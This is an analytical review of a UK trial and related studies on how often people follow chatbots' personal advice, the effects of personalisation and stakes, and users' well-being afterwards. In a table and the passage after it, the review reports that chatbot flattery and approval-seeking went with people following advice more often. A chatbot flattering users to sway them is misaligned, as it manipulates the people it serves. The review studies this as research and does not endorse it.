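If people have a 20% chance of following each suggestion, independently of the others, their chance of following at least one is 59% with four suggestions and 74% with six. These percentages are close to the hobby and advice groups' rates in the 2025 version. The four and six are made up, but the advice group did get advice more often than the hobby group, in longer messages. Some or all of the gap could come from the advice group having more suggestions to choose from, even if they were no more willing to follow each one. In the 2025 version, people who reported following advice had received it in a slightly larger share of the chatbot's messages than those who didn't. The researchers did not vary the amount of advice, so they can't tell whether it caused the gap.

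Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that made them look good. The procedure gave people some reason to say yes, which had no drawback for them. Many would have had to admit otherwise that they had done nothing about a problem they had spent 20 minutes discussing.

People in the UK trial could also have under-reported following the advice, if they took up a suggestion and later remembered it as their own idea. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people who had donated their chat histories, and found that people were often unaware of how they used chatbots as authorities on personal questions, for example by leaving judgements or decisions to the chatbot.

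If people who hadn't followed the advice were equally likely in both groups to say they had, both reported rates would be too high, but the gap between them would be too small. For example, if everyone who followed the advice said so, and one in five of those who didn't also said yes, a true rate of *t* would be reported as *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*). The 2025 figures would then imply true rates of about 70% for the advice group and 49% for the hobby group, a gap of 20 points instead of 16. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than either rate. However, the reported gap would be too large if people who had confided a problem felt more pressure to say yes than people who had chatted about a hobby.

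### Advice that people would have followed anyway

Even people who truthfully say they followed the advice might have done the same thing without it. For example, a person who picks lack of exercise from a list of health problems may already be planning to join a gym. If the chatbot then recommends exercise and they join, they count as having followed its advice.

Luettgau and colleagues write that the chatbots "exert substantial behavioural influence". Measuring that influence would require comparing people who got advice with people who had the same problems and got none. If 75% of the first group and 50% of the second took up exercise, the advice would have changed the behaviour of 25 people in 100, not 75. The hobby group can't serve as the comparison because its members reported on advice about their hobbies.

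How much this matters probably depends on the advice. Many people already know they should sleep more or drink less, and some would have tried within the next few weeks anyway. Fewer would have thought on their own of asking their manager for a specific change to their duties.

### What a behavioural check would look like

The researchers had stored the conversations, so they could have asked about particular suggestions instead of advice in general. They could have picked one concrete step from each participant's transcript, such as booking a doctor's appointment or applying for a certain kind of job, and included it in a list of steps at the follow-up. They could then have asked which steps the participant had taken, without saying which one came from the chatbot.

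The list should include some steps that the chatbot never suggested. People will report taking a few of these, either because they took them anyway or because they tend to say yes. If 30% report taking a comparable step that the chatbot did not suggest and 50% report taking one that it did, the 20-point difference is a much better estimate of the chatbot's influence than the 50%.

The researchers could improve the estimate further by randomly assigning some people with problems to a waiting list, asking them the same questions two or three weeks later, and only then offering them the conversation. This would show how many people book the appointment without a chatbot.

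For some steps, the researchers could also ask for evidence, such as an appointment confirmation, a phone's step count or a copy of a job application. This works less well for relationships, because nobody can easily verify that a participant listened more patiently to their partner, and asking the partner would invade the privacy of both. Telling people in advance that someone will check may also make them more likely to follow the advice. Checking a random subset, with consent, would at least show how far the self-reports can be trusted.

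### How psychologists usually measure advice-taking

Most research on advice-taking uses a simpler task, in which the researcher can see exactly how far a person moves. The participant, known as the judge, first makes an estimate alone. They then see someone else's estimate and can revise their own. Researchers summarise the result as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

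Suppose someone guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants. An adviser says 60,000, and the person changes their guess to 46,000. They have moved 6,000 of the 20,000 between their first guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice matches the first guess.

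People in these experiments commonly move less than halfway toward the advice, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. Luettgau and colleagues call the rates in their own study surprising, citing findings from this literature that people take advice selectively and tend to reject it when it conflicts with what they already think.

The two kinds of result can describe the same behaviour. Suppose the average weight of advice in a group of 100 people is 0.3. All 100 may have moved 30% of the way towards the advice, in which case every one of them could say they had followed it to some extent, or 30 may have adopted it completely while 70 ignored it. An average weight of 0.3 is therefore compatible with any rate of following from 30% to 100%, including 75%.

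The tasks also differ. In the standard experiment, people receive advice that contradicts an answer they have just committed to, whereas many participants in the UK trial may have had no plan for the advice to contradict. They could also object to a suggestion and ask for another, and in half of the advice conditions the chatbot had instructions to reach decisions jointly with the user. People probably follow advice more often when they have helped to shape it.

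### Whether people avoid advice from machines

Another reason for the researchers' surprise is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on advice from a machine. The term comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. In 2018 the three found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. People may be more willing to take a chatbot's advice for this reason, because they can push back on a suggestion until it suits them.

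Luettgau and colleagues report no evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to follow advice less when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. But the UK trial had no human advisers, so it could hardly have detected this tendency. If 75% of people followed the chatbot's advice, that would suggest aversion if 90% would have followed the same advice from a friend, and the opposite if only 60% would have.

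Studies that compare human and AI advice have mixed results. In a study described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants read health advice on eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, or on whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort. They rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from a human nurse, 3.13 from an AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. They also said they would be more willing to follow the human nurse's advice. Their aversion to AI was modest, and they were responding to an imaginary situation.

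Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the reverse. Participants discussed whether to donate money with either a chatbot or another person, and rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers and more often gave an opinion and justified their recommendations.

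However, trust ratings may be a weak predictor of whether people take advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett asked people to judge everyday moral dilemmas and then gave them advice. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the AI's advice changed their minds just as much.

Landes and colleagues also distinguish between being convinced by an AI's reasons and simply deferring to it. Researchers can tell these apart by varying the reasons while keeping the adviser the same. Akbulut and colleagues report that few people adopted the AI's moral advice when it was badly justified, which is some evidence against blind deference. The UK trial can't make this distinction, because a participant who weighed a suggestion carefully and one who just did what the chatbot said would both answer yes.

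### Experiments with real choices

Several experiments avoid self-report by recording a choice participants make during the study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five of them with 3,132 people in total. Participants could decline to answer any of the difficult questions they were given. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, so they could tell whether people were using the AI or knew the answer themselves.

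With the AI available, participants almost stopped declining to answer questions. They answered more questions but were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for and followed the AI's advice less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

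This supports the UK trial's general finding that people readily take AI advice, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. It also suggests that how often people follow advice depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. Most people in the UK trial reported following even high-stakes advice, but nobody observed whether they did.

Financial choices suit this kind of research because the advice and the decision are both numbers. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses an experiment in which people choose a pension portfolio, and their choices could be used to calculate a weight of advice directly. If someone plans to put 30% of their pension into shares, an AI recommends 60% and they settle on 45%, the weight is 0.5 because they moved halfway to the recommendation. The same calculation isn't possible for advice without numbers, such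 as a suggestion to talk to one's sister.

Cheung's donation experiment included a group that received no advice, which the UK trial lacked. People who talked to a chatbot thought highly of it, but their donation decisions did not differ from those of people who had talked to another person or to nobody. The experiment tested only one decision about giving money away, and people may have firmer views about charity than about how to sleep better. Averages can also look the same when advice leads some people to give more and others to give less.

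Even so, this result is compatible with the UK trial's 75%, because they measure different things. If a chatbot encourages ten people to donate who already intended to, and they all do, then all ten followed its advice by the UK trial's measure. But if ten similar people who got no advice also donated, the chatbot had no effect.

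## What made people more or less likely to follow the advice

Within the advice group, the researchers randomised three things: whether the chatbot had information about the user, whether it had the long safety prompt, and whether it had instructions to give actionable advice. Because these were randomised, the trial can show cause and effect for them. The researchers also looked at many factors they had not randomised, such as people's age, the seriousness of their problem and how much the chatbot flattered them.

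### The effect of personalisation

In the 2025 version, 77.7% of people with a personalised chatbot reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of those without one, a difference of about 4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 8). Luettgau and colleagues think the extra information let GPT-4o fit its suggestions to people's circumstances, which made them easier to carry out. Personalised chatbots didn't give advice more often, so the amount of advice is unlikely to explain the difference.

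The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The researchers tested seven possible effects of the prompts on advice-following (three settings and four interactions between them), and only this one had an interval that excluded zero. If none of the seven were real, at least one interval would still exclude zero roughly 30% of the time.

The safety and actionable prompts had no clear effect. Each comparison splits the same people in half, so the intervals for these two prompts should be about as wide as the one for personalisation, roughly 4 points either side of the estimate. The trial can therefore rule out a large effect of either prompt, but not one of 2 or 3 points. Even if concrete steps are easier to follow than general suggestions, the actionable prompt may have had little effect because GPT-4o probably gave plenty of concrete steps without it.

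It is unclear whether the personalisation effect held across the three models in the 2026 version, because neither 山下 nor ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports separate rates for the personalised and non-personalised chatbots. However, rates of following the advice ranged only from 74.6% to 79.3% across the eight advice conditions, so the four personalised conditions can't have differed from the other four by more than 4.7 points on average. Chance alone would produce about that range among eight groups of this size. If personalisation had also added 4 points, the range would probably have been over 7 points, and it would have been as narrow as 4.7 only about one time in 25. The effect was therefore probably smaller in the full sample than in the 2025 version, though it may not have disappeared.

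### Google DeepMind's trial of personalisation

Akbulut and colleagues studied personalisation over a longer period. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Each day had its own task, from describing a healthy relationship on the first to planning a difficult conversation on the last.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started afresh every day. The memory-based chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey-based chatbot received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the memory-based chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the control, and the survey-based chatbot 0.94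 points more.

After each session, participants rated how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice from that day. This measures intention, whereas the UK trial asked people weeks later what they had done. After the first session, agreement was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group, and 0.39 points lower in the survey group. It then rose by 0.08 points per session in the control group and somewhat faster in the survey group. By the fifth session, the estimated gap below the control group was about 0.2 points for the survey group and 0.26 points for the memory group.

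The researchers suggest that people may have found it intrusive when a chatbot they had just met seemed to know them. This can't explain the result in the memory group, because its chatbot had no memories to draw on in the first session. But it already had the same personalisation instructions as the survey-based chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the lower ratings. They told the chatbot that very few of its responses should be generic. A chatbot trying to follow them without any information about the user may have given worse advice.

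To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants at the end of the study to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They offered ten cents for each physically possible use and a two-dollar bonus if the whole list was valid. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers counted how many impossible suggestions each person copied. On average, the memory group copied 0.12 more than the control group and the survey group 0.17 more, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

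The paperclip task is a rather odd measure of reliance on personal advice. The suggestions weren't personalised, nothing important depended on them, and the list of impossible uses is debatable. It includes picking a deadbolt lock and replacing a compass needle, but people do pick some locks with paperclips, and a magnetised paperclip can point north. Some participants who appeared to over-rely on the AI may have known of ways these uses could work.

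Many of the larger changes happened in all three groups over time. People felt closer to the chatbot, by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how fast these ratings rose. People also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI. After the fifth session, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people for advice, but the survey group remained about as willing as before to ask friends and experts.

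Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure affected several outcomes more than personalisation did. This is plausible, but they randomised only the personalisation. Everyone had five sessions, so the effect of exposure can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed during the week. In particular, a plan for a specific conversation is easier to act on than a description of an ideal relationship, so people might have been more willing to act on the fifth day's advice even if that had been their first session.

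### Why the two trials disagree about personalisation

In the UK trial, personalisation slightly raised the share of people who followed the advice, while in Google DeepMind's trial it lowered people's stated willingness to do so, at least at first. The UK researchers added personal information to the end of the prompt without telling GPT-4o what to do with it, and much of it concerned the participant's health and mood. Google DeepMind gave its survey-based chatbot a profile that included things like diet and political views, and told it to work relevant details into its replies. Knowing how someone sleeps probably helps more with advice on tiredness than knowing their hobbies does with advice on forgiveness.

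Personalisation mattered less than one might expect in both trials. The UK effect is equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.3, so they could easily have missed one that small. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalising political arguments had a small effect on their persuasiveness compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. In contrast, Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

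Luettgau and colleagues suggest that their 4 points may be a lower bound, because a consumer chatbot may remember tens or hundreds of conversations. In Google DeepMind's memory condition, people became no more willing to follow advice from a chatbot that remembered up to four earlier conversations, which is some evidence against this. A regular user has far more than four conversations in a year, so the effect of a long memory remains unknown.

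### How the researchers scored severity and stakes

The UK researchers also wanted to know whether people followed advice only when little depended on it. They scored how serious the problem was (severity) separately from how demanding the advice was (stakes).

Participants in the advice group rated the severity of their own problem, and an autograder rated it again from the transcript. The autograder's scale ran from 1, for minor inconveniences such as misplacing things, to 5, for emergencies that need immediate intervention. The two ratings agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean that both ranked the problems in the same order. The researchers combined them using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures the most variation in them. With two positively correlated measures on a common scale, it weights both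 equally, so the severity score is essentially an average of the two ratings.

For stakes, autograders picked out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rated its consequences, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Reading something counted as low in consequences, applying for a job as moderate and getting divorced as very high. The time scale ran from under five minutes to more than eight hours. The same method then gave

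stakes = 0.66 × consequences + 0.65 × irreversibility + 0.38 × time

This score captures 57.5% of the variation in the three ratings. Time counts for less in the score because it was less closely related to the other two ratings. Learning a language, for example, takes many hours, but a person can give it up at any point.

The severity of a person's problem was only weakly correlated with the stakes of the advice (0.18), so people with serious problems didn't usually get drastic advice. Someone with a frightening symptom might be told to see a doctor, which takes an hour and doesn't commit them to anything.

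### Whether people were more cautious when more was at stake

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Very severe problems | 62% followed the advice | 64% |
| High-stakes and very high-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |
| Advice group overall | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the condition |

In the 2025 version, people were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity and least likely to follow it about very severe ones. This inverted-U shape is reasonably well supported, since the interval for the curve excludes zero. People with trivial problems may not have bothered to act, and those with very serious ones may have been more cautious, less able to act, or dealing with problems that a chatbot's advice could not fix. ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that people in the 2026 version were also slightly less likely to follow advice as problems became more serious.

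Luettgau and colleagues report that the stakes made no difference to how often people followed the advice, because the interval for the trend includes zero, though only just. They estimate that the log-odds of following the advice fell by 0.08 for each point on the stakes score, with an interval from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.01. If the researchers first put the three ratings on a common scale, as is usual, the central estimate means that people followed advice with stakes one standard deviation above average about 4 percentage points less often than advice with stakes one standard deviation below. With the largest fall in the interval, the gap would be about 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with people being no more cautious about higher-stakes advice, or moderately more cautious.

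### Other things that went with following the advice

The table below lists the associations in the 2025 version whose intervals exclude zero. To make them easier to compare, the last column shows what a rate of 75% would become after one step up in each predictor.

| Predictor | Change in log-odds per step (95% interval) | Rate after one step up from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow the advice | 0.66 (0.50 to 0.81) | 85% |
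| Religious belief | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.71) | 83% |
| Chatbot seeking the user's approval | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.82) | 83% |
| Chatbot flattering the user | 0.42 (0.09 to 0.76) | 82% |
| Finding the advice surprising | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 77% |
| Experience with chatbots | 0.09 (0.002 to 0.18) | 77% |
| Older age group | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.01) | 73% |

The size of a one-step difference depends on the measure. Religious belief has only two values, so one step is the whole difference between believers and non-believers. Flattery and approval-seeking are scored from 0 to 3 and averaged over a conversation, so a full step may be a large difference. Neither gender nor education was detectably associated with following advice.

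Of the ratings people gave after the conversation, their intention to follow the advice best predicted whether they followed it. Once the researchers had accounted for intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was made no detectable difference. These qualities may still matter to people, because someone who finds advice valuable will usually intend to follow it, so the value rating adds little to a model that already includes intention.

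It is less obvious why people followed surprising advice more often. They may have already tried the obvious suggestions, or remembered the surprising ones better when the researchers asked two or three weeks later. In the experiment with nurses and AI that PsyPost describes, the researchers randomly varied whether medically accurate advice matched common expectations, and this mattered more to participants than who gave it. That seems to favour familiar advice. However, advice can be new to someone without contradicting what they believe, and Luettgau and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were especially likely to take advice that offered a new perspective, provided it was not too extreme.

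Advice density was about 5 percentage points higher for people who followed the advice than for those who didn't.

Luettgau and colleagues report no evidence that overall sycophancy was related to advice-following, but they probably printed the wrong interval for this result. They give an estimate of 0.30 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.13, which can't be right because the estimate lies outside it. The interval for user engagement, reported just before in the same sentence, runs from −0.02 to 0.64 and has 0.30 almost exactly in the middle, so they probably swapped the two. If so, the interval for overall sycophancy barely includes zero, and people may well have followed advice more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Luettgau and colleagues found associations with flattery and approval-seeking only when they later split the sycophancy score into its five parts.

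The association with age fits Uswitch's poll, in which young adults were more likely to act on a chatbot's advice without a second opinion. Advanced Television reports that 35% of people under 35 had told an AI something they had never told another person, compared with 17% of all adults. The age difference in the UK trial was modest, as the rates of following advice would differ by about 6 percentage points between people four age groups apart.

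### Why these associations do not show causes

Participants helped to shape their conversations with the chatbot. Suppose someone already keen to start running tells the chatbot, which praises their determination. The autograder records flattery, and the participant goes running. Cases like this would link flattery with following advice even if the praise had no effect. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that motivation or personality could affect both what the chatbot writes and what the user does later.

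The same applies to the differences between groups. Religious participants may have brought different problems, received advice that was easier to follow, or been more inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and experience with chatbots, but believers and non-believers may have differed in other ways.

The researchers also compared 29 statistical models of severity, stakes and personal characteristics, and reported the results of the one that fitted best. Choosing a model this way tends to make its intervals too narrow. A model with only severity and stakes, without the inverted-U shape, fitted slightly worse than one that assumed everyone was equally likely to follow advice. Most of the best model's improvement in fit came from the personal characteristics.

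### The argument that safeguards should sit with developers

Luettgau and colleagues argue from the trial's results that people do not rely on a chatbot less when the stakes are higher, so users' own discretion is poor protection and developers should build in robust safeguards. They also want careful oversight of memory features, since personalisation made people more likely to follow advice.

The evidence that people ignore the stakes is too weak to support this argument. Only seven people in the 2025 version received advice in the "very high" category, so the result mostly reflects advice one level down. Even the 2026 version would have only about 20 such people if the proportion stayed the same. An autograder rated the stakes, and participants may have seen them differently, as they often did with severity, in which case they may not have been more cautious because they didn't see the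 risk.

The stakes scores and the answers about following advice also differ in scope. An autograder scored the stakes of the most important suggestion in each conversation, but participants reported whether they had followed the advice in general. If a chatbot suggested changing careers and going to bed earlier, a person who only went to bed earlier could count as having followed high-stakes advice.

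Even if people did follow high-stakes advice just as often, this wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Suppose that following good advice brings a benefit *B*, following bad advice does harm *H*, and *p* is the probability that the advice is good. Following it is worthwhile if

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If good advice would help as much as bad advice would hurt, advice is worth following whenever it is more likely to be good than bad. Making both the benefit and the harm ten times larger doesn't change this. People should demand more confidence only when the possible harm grows faster than the possible benefit, as it might with an irreversible decision. Advice to see a doctor about chest pain could have an enormous benefit, and the harm is a wasted afternoon, so people should follow it even if they have doubts.

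The trial also gave people little reason for distrust, because the filter removed replies it flagged as harmful. To find out whether people rely on chatbots too much, researchers need to include some bad advice and see who rejects it. Marcoccia and colleagues did this using wrong answers, and Landes and colleagues used weak justifications. Their results suggest that users are somewhat discerning, but not enough to protect themselves reliably.

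Developer safeguards are useful even if people consider the stakes before following advice. If more than 60% of people follow high-stakes advice, a bad suggestion can do a lot of damage, even if 80% follow trivial advice. Users in the University of Oxford trial of medical scenarios also struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is a more direct reason for concern because people can't reject bad advice that looks sound to them. Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the trial's lead medical practitioner, warned that chatbots can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help. Developers can test a model on thousands of cases and fix a fault for every user at once.

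The UK trial is less useful to developers choosing safeguards, because harmful replies were too rare to show whether the safety prompt reduced them. A filter also can't supply a symptom that the user forgot to mention, so in those cases the chatbot would need to ask better questions before giving advice.

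## What happened to well-being after the conversation

Right after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's. Two to three weeks later, the groups showed no detectable difference. The effect sizes below come from the 2025 version, so they describe conversations with GPT-4o only.

### How the researchers measured well-being

Luettgau and colleagues gave participants the same ten questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and at follow-up.

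| Questionnaire | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-2 | Depression | 2 |
| GAD-2 | Anxiety | 2 |
| Somatic Symptom Scale, shortened | Physical symptoms | 6 |
| Jenkins Sleep Scale | Sleep | 4 |
| WHO-5 | General well-being | 5 |
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) questions | Life satisfaction and happiness | 4 |
| Social Well-Being Scale | Social life | 15 |
| JAWS | Feelings about work | 30 |
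| PANAS | Positive and negative emotions | 20 |
| Affect Grid | Current mood | 2 |

The lengths given for the ONS questions, JAWS and PANAS are those of the standard versions, and they bring the total to the 90 questions the researchers report.

One PHQ-2 question asks how often in the last two weeks the person has felt down, depressed or hopeless, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). One ONS question asks how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays, from 0 to 10. More than half of the 90 questions (those in JAWS, PANAS and the Affect Grid) ask people to rate their feelings, so the well-being score largely measures mood.

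Answers to these questions overlap a lot, since someone who is depressed will often sleep badly and enjoy work less too. The researchers used factor analysis to reduce the 90 answers to one number. This method assumes that each answer depends partly on a hidden quantity, in this case general well-being, and partly on things specific to that question:

answer to question *j* = *λ*ⱼ × well-being + remainder

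The loading *λ*ⱼ measures how closely question *j* tracks general well-being. If every answer is on a common scale, two questions with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A computer searched for the 90 loadings whose products came closest to the correlations in the data. The researchers then estimated each person's well-being from their answers, giving more weight to the questions with stronger loadings.

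The researchers calculated the loadings from the first round of questionnaires and reused them for the other two, so people's scores could change only if their answers did. They also limited the analysis to a single factor. Allowing several might have separated physical symptoms from feelings about work, for example.

The factor explained 27.3% of the variance in the answers. This percentage is the average of the squared loadings, so a typical question had a loading of about 0.52. The other roughly 73% comes from chance and things particular to each question, such as a bad back or a noisy bedroom. The score can still be precise, because much of this variation cancels out over 90 questions. But it would hardly change if a chatbot's advice helped someone with only one thing, such as sleep, because only a handful of the answers would improve.

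People's scores in any two rounds had a correlation of at least 0.89, so those who were happier than most at the start were usually happier than most at the end. If scores vary equally in each round, the standard deviation of the changes is at most √(2 × (1 − 0.89)) = 0.47 times that of the scores. Comparing changes instead of raw scores therefore removes most of the variation between people and makes small effects much easier to detect.

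Higher scores mean greater well-being, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation among the participants, as is usual in factor analysis.

### Immediately after the conversation

The advice group's change in well-being was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). This is a small difference. If someone exactly in the middle of the sample dropped by 0.09, about four people in every hundred would overtake them.

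Accounts of this result seem to contradict each other. Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but in their discussion that conversations "temporarily boosted" it. ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that both groups in the 2026 version felt better right after talking to the chatbot, while 山下 reports that the advice group had lower well-being than the hobby group.

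These statements can all be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose the hobby group's well-being rises by 0.15 from its starting point and the advice group's rises by 0.06. Both groups feel better than they did half an hour earlier, but the advice group's gain is 0.09 smaller. "Reduced" is accurate only in comparison with talking about a hobby. The researchers also write that discussing a problem "initially even made people feel worse", which would mislead readers who take it to mean worse than before the conversation.

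The rise is weaker evidence than the gap between the groups. The researchers randomly assigned people to a topic, so the topic caused the gap, unless it arose by chance. But no group filled in the questionnaires twice without a conversation in between, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the rise. People often report fewer bad feelings the second time they answer the same questions, and some may have been relieved to be nearly finished.

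Several of the questionnaires are also poorly suited to measuring a change over half an hour. In their standard versions, the PHQ-2, GAD-2 and WHO-5 cover the last two weeks, and JAWS covers the last month. A short chat can't change how often someone felt hopeless over the past two weeks, though it may affect how they remember it. So most of the immediate difference probably comes from the questions about current mood.

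### Two to three weeks later

At follow-up, the change in well-being since the start was 0.02 lower in the advice group than in the hobby group, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The claim that people were no happier is based on this result.

The interval spans only 0.11, although the hobby group had fewer than 250 people left at follow-up. It would have spanned about 0.27 if the researchers had compared raw scores. The actual width implies that the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, whereas the size of the groups alone would suggest 0.21.

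The trial makes it very unlikely that discussing a problem, rather than a hobby, raised people's well-being by more than 0.04 standard deviations on average, or lowered it by more than 0.07. A gain of 0.04 would move a person in the middle of the sample past fewer than two people in a hundred.

This result applies only to the average. If one person in 25 gained a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the interval. The average would stay the same if the advice helped some people and harmed others equally. The interval also can't rule out improvements that the score barely captures, such as finally dealing with a debt.

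### The three models in the 2026 version

The 2026 version found the same pattern in a larger sample. 山下 reports that by follow-up both groups were back at their original level and the gap between them had disappeared. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, well-being rose and then returned to baseline with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro alike.

Neither gives the size of the effects, overall or for each model, but the sample size roughly indicates how precise the estimates are. With 6,474 people, the interval for the difference at follow-up should extend about 0.03 either side of the estimate, compared with nearly 0.06 in the 2025 version. If the added participants were split evenly between Llama and Gemini, each model had a little over 2,000 people, and its interval would be about as wide as in the 2025 version.

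The trial shows that none of the three models had a large lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies. Its results aren't precise enough to rank the models, because it would probably not detect a difference of up to about 0.08 between two models' effects.

### Personalisation's small benefit

Within the advice group, people whose chatbot had information about them scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). The safety and actionable prompts made no detectable difference at either time.

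| Compared with the hobby group | Personalised chatbot (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| At follow-up | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Even with a personalised chatbot, people were no better off than if they had discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset a loss from discussing a problem, rather than providing a real benefit. If so, people with a non-personalised chatbot should have been worse off than the hobby group at follow-up. Judging by the figures, they were about 0.05 behind, but the interval for this gap would be roughly as wide as the one for personalised chatbots and would just include zero. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a lasting loss is weak.

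The benefit of personalisation may be due to chance. The researchers tested the same seven effects of the prompts as for advice-following, but at two times, making 14 in total. If none of these effects were real, there would be a little under a 50% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. Personalisation also raised the share of people who followed the advice, which is slightly reassuring, but both results come from the same people, so they are weaker evidence than results from two separate trials would be.

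The rise in advice-following can't explain the benefit. Personalisation raised the share of people who followed the advice by 4 percentage points, and those who followed it scored 0.11 higher than those who didn't. Even if following the advice caused that whole difference, 4 more people in 100 following it would raise the average score by only 0.004, less than a tenth of the effect. If the benefit is real, most of it must have come from something else, such as the advice suiting people better.

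### Whether people thought the advice had helped

At follow-up, the researchers also asked participants, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The two groups gave similar answers on a five-point scale. None of the three prompt settings made a detectable difference overall.

In the advice group, people who had followed the advice rated it 1.00 point higher than those who hadn't (interval 0.91 to 1.08). In the hobby group, the difference was 0.98 points (0.76 to 1.19). Within the advice group, the difference was 0.20 points larger for people with a personalised chatbot than for the others (0.02 to 0.37).

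The wording makes the one-point difference hard to interpret. The question was about "the advice you followed", but people who hadn't followed any also had to answer it. Many of them would naturally give a low or neutral answer, because advice they had ignored could hardly have made them feel better.

It is a bit surprising that the two groups' average ratings were so similar. The share of people who followed the advice was 16 percentage points higher in the advice group, and these people gave higher ratings, so the group's average should have been about 0.16 points higher. A difference of that size is near the limit of what the trial could detect, so chance may have hidden it.

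Luettgau and colleagues report little data in the two lowest categories, meaning that most people were at least neutral about whether the advice had made them feel better. The hobby group gave equally good ratings, and neither group's well-being score stayed above its starting level. People's own ratings of advice therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether it has a lasting effect, and researchers who had asked only for those ratings could easily have concluded that AI advice works.

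### People whose symptoms got worse

An average can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety had worsened by the follow-up. They measured depression with the PHQ-2 and anxiety with the GAD-2, both two-question screens scored from 0 to 6. A score of 3 or more is the usual threshold for a fuller assessment, though it isn't a diagnosis.

The researchers counted worsening in two ways. One was crossing the threshold, from below 3 to 3 or above, and the other was a rise of at least two points, which they call reliable deterioration. A rise from 2 to 3 meets only the first definition, and a rise from 0 to 2 meets only the second.

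About 6% to 8% of people in each condition got worse by these measures, with very similar rates in the advice and hobby groups. Talking to a chatbot did not necessarily cause this, because symptoms of depression and anxiety fluctuate, and some people in any large group will feel worse after two or three weeks whatever they did. On a scale this short, changing one answer from "not at all" to "more than half the days" is enough to count as reliable deterioration.

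The comparison between the groups is more informative, but it is much less precise than the comparison of average well-being. Each condition had about 240 people at follow-up, so 6% to 8% is only 15 to 20 people. If 7% of the hobby group got worse, the interval for the difference between the groups would extend more than 3 percentage points in each direction. The 2025 version can therefore rule out that discussing a problem doubled the share of people who got worse, but not that it raised the share from 7% to 10%, which would be a serious effect.

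### People who followed the advice compared with people who did not

People who followed the chatbot's advice had better changes in well-being than people who didn't, in both groups.

| Advantage of those who followed the advice (95% interval) | Advice group | Hobby group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| At follow-up | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

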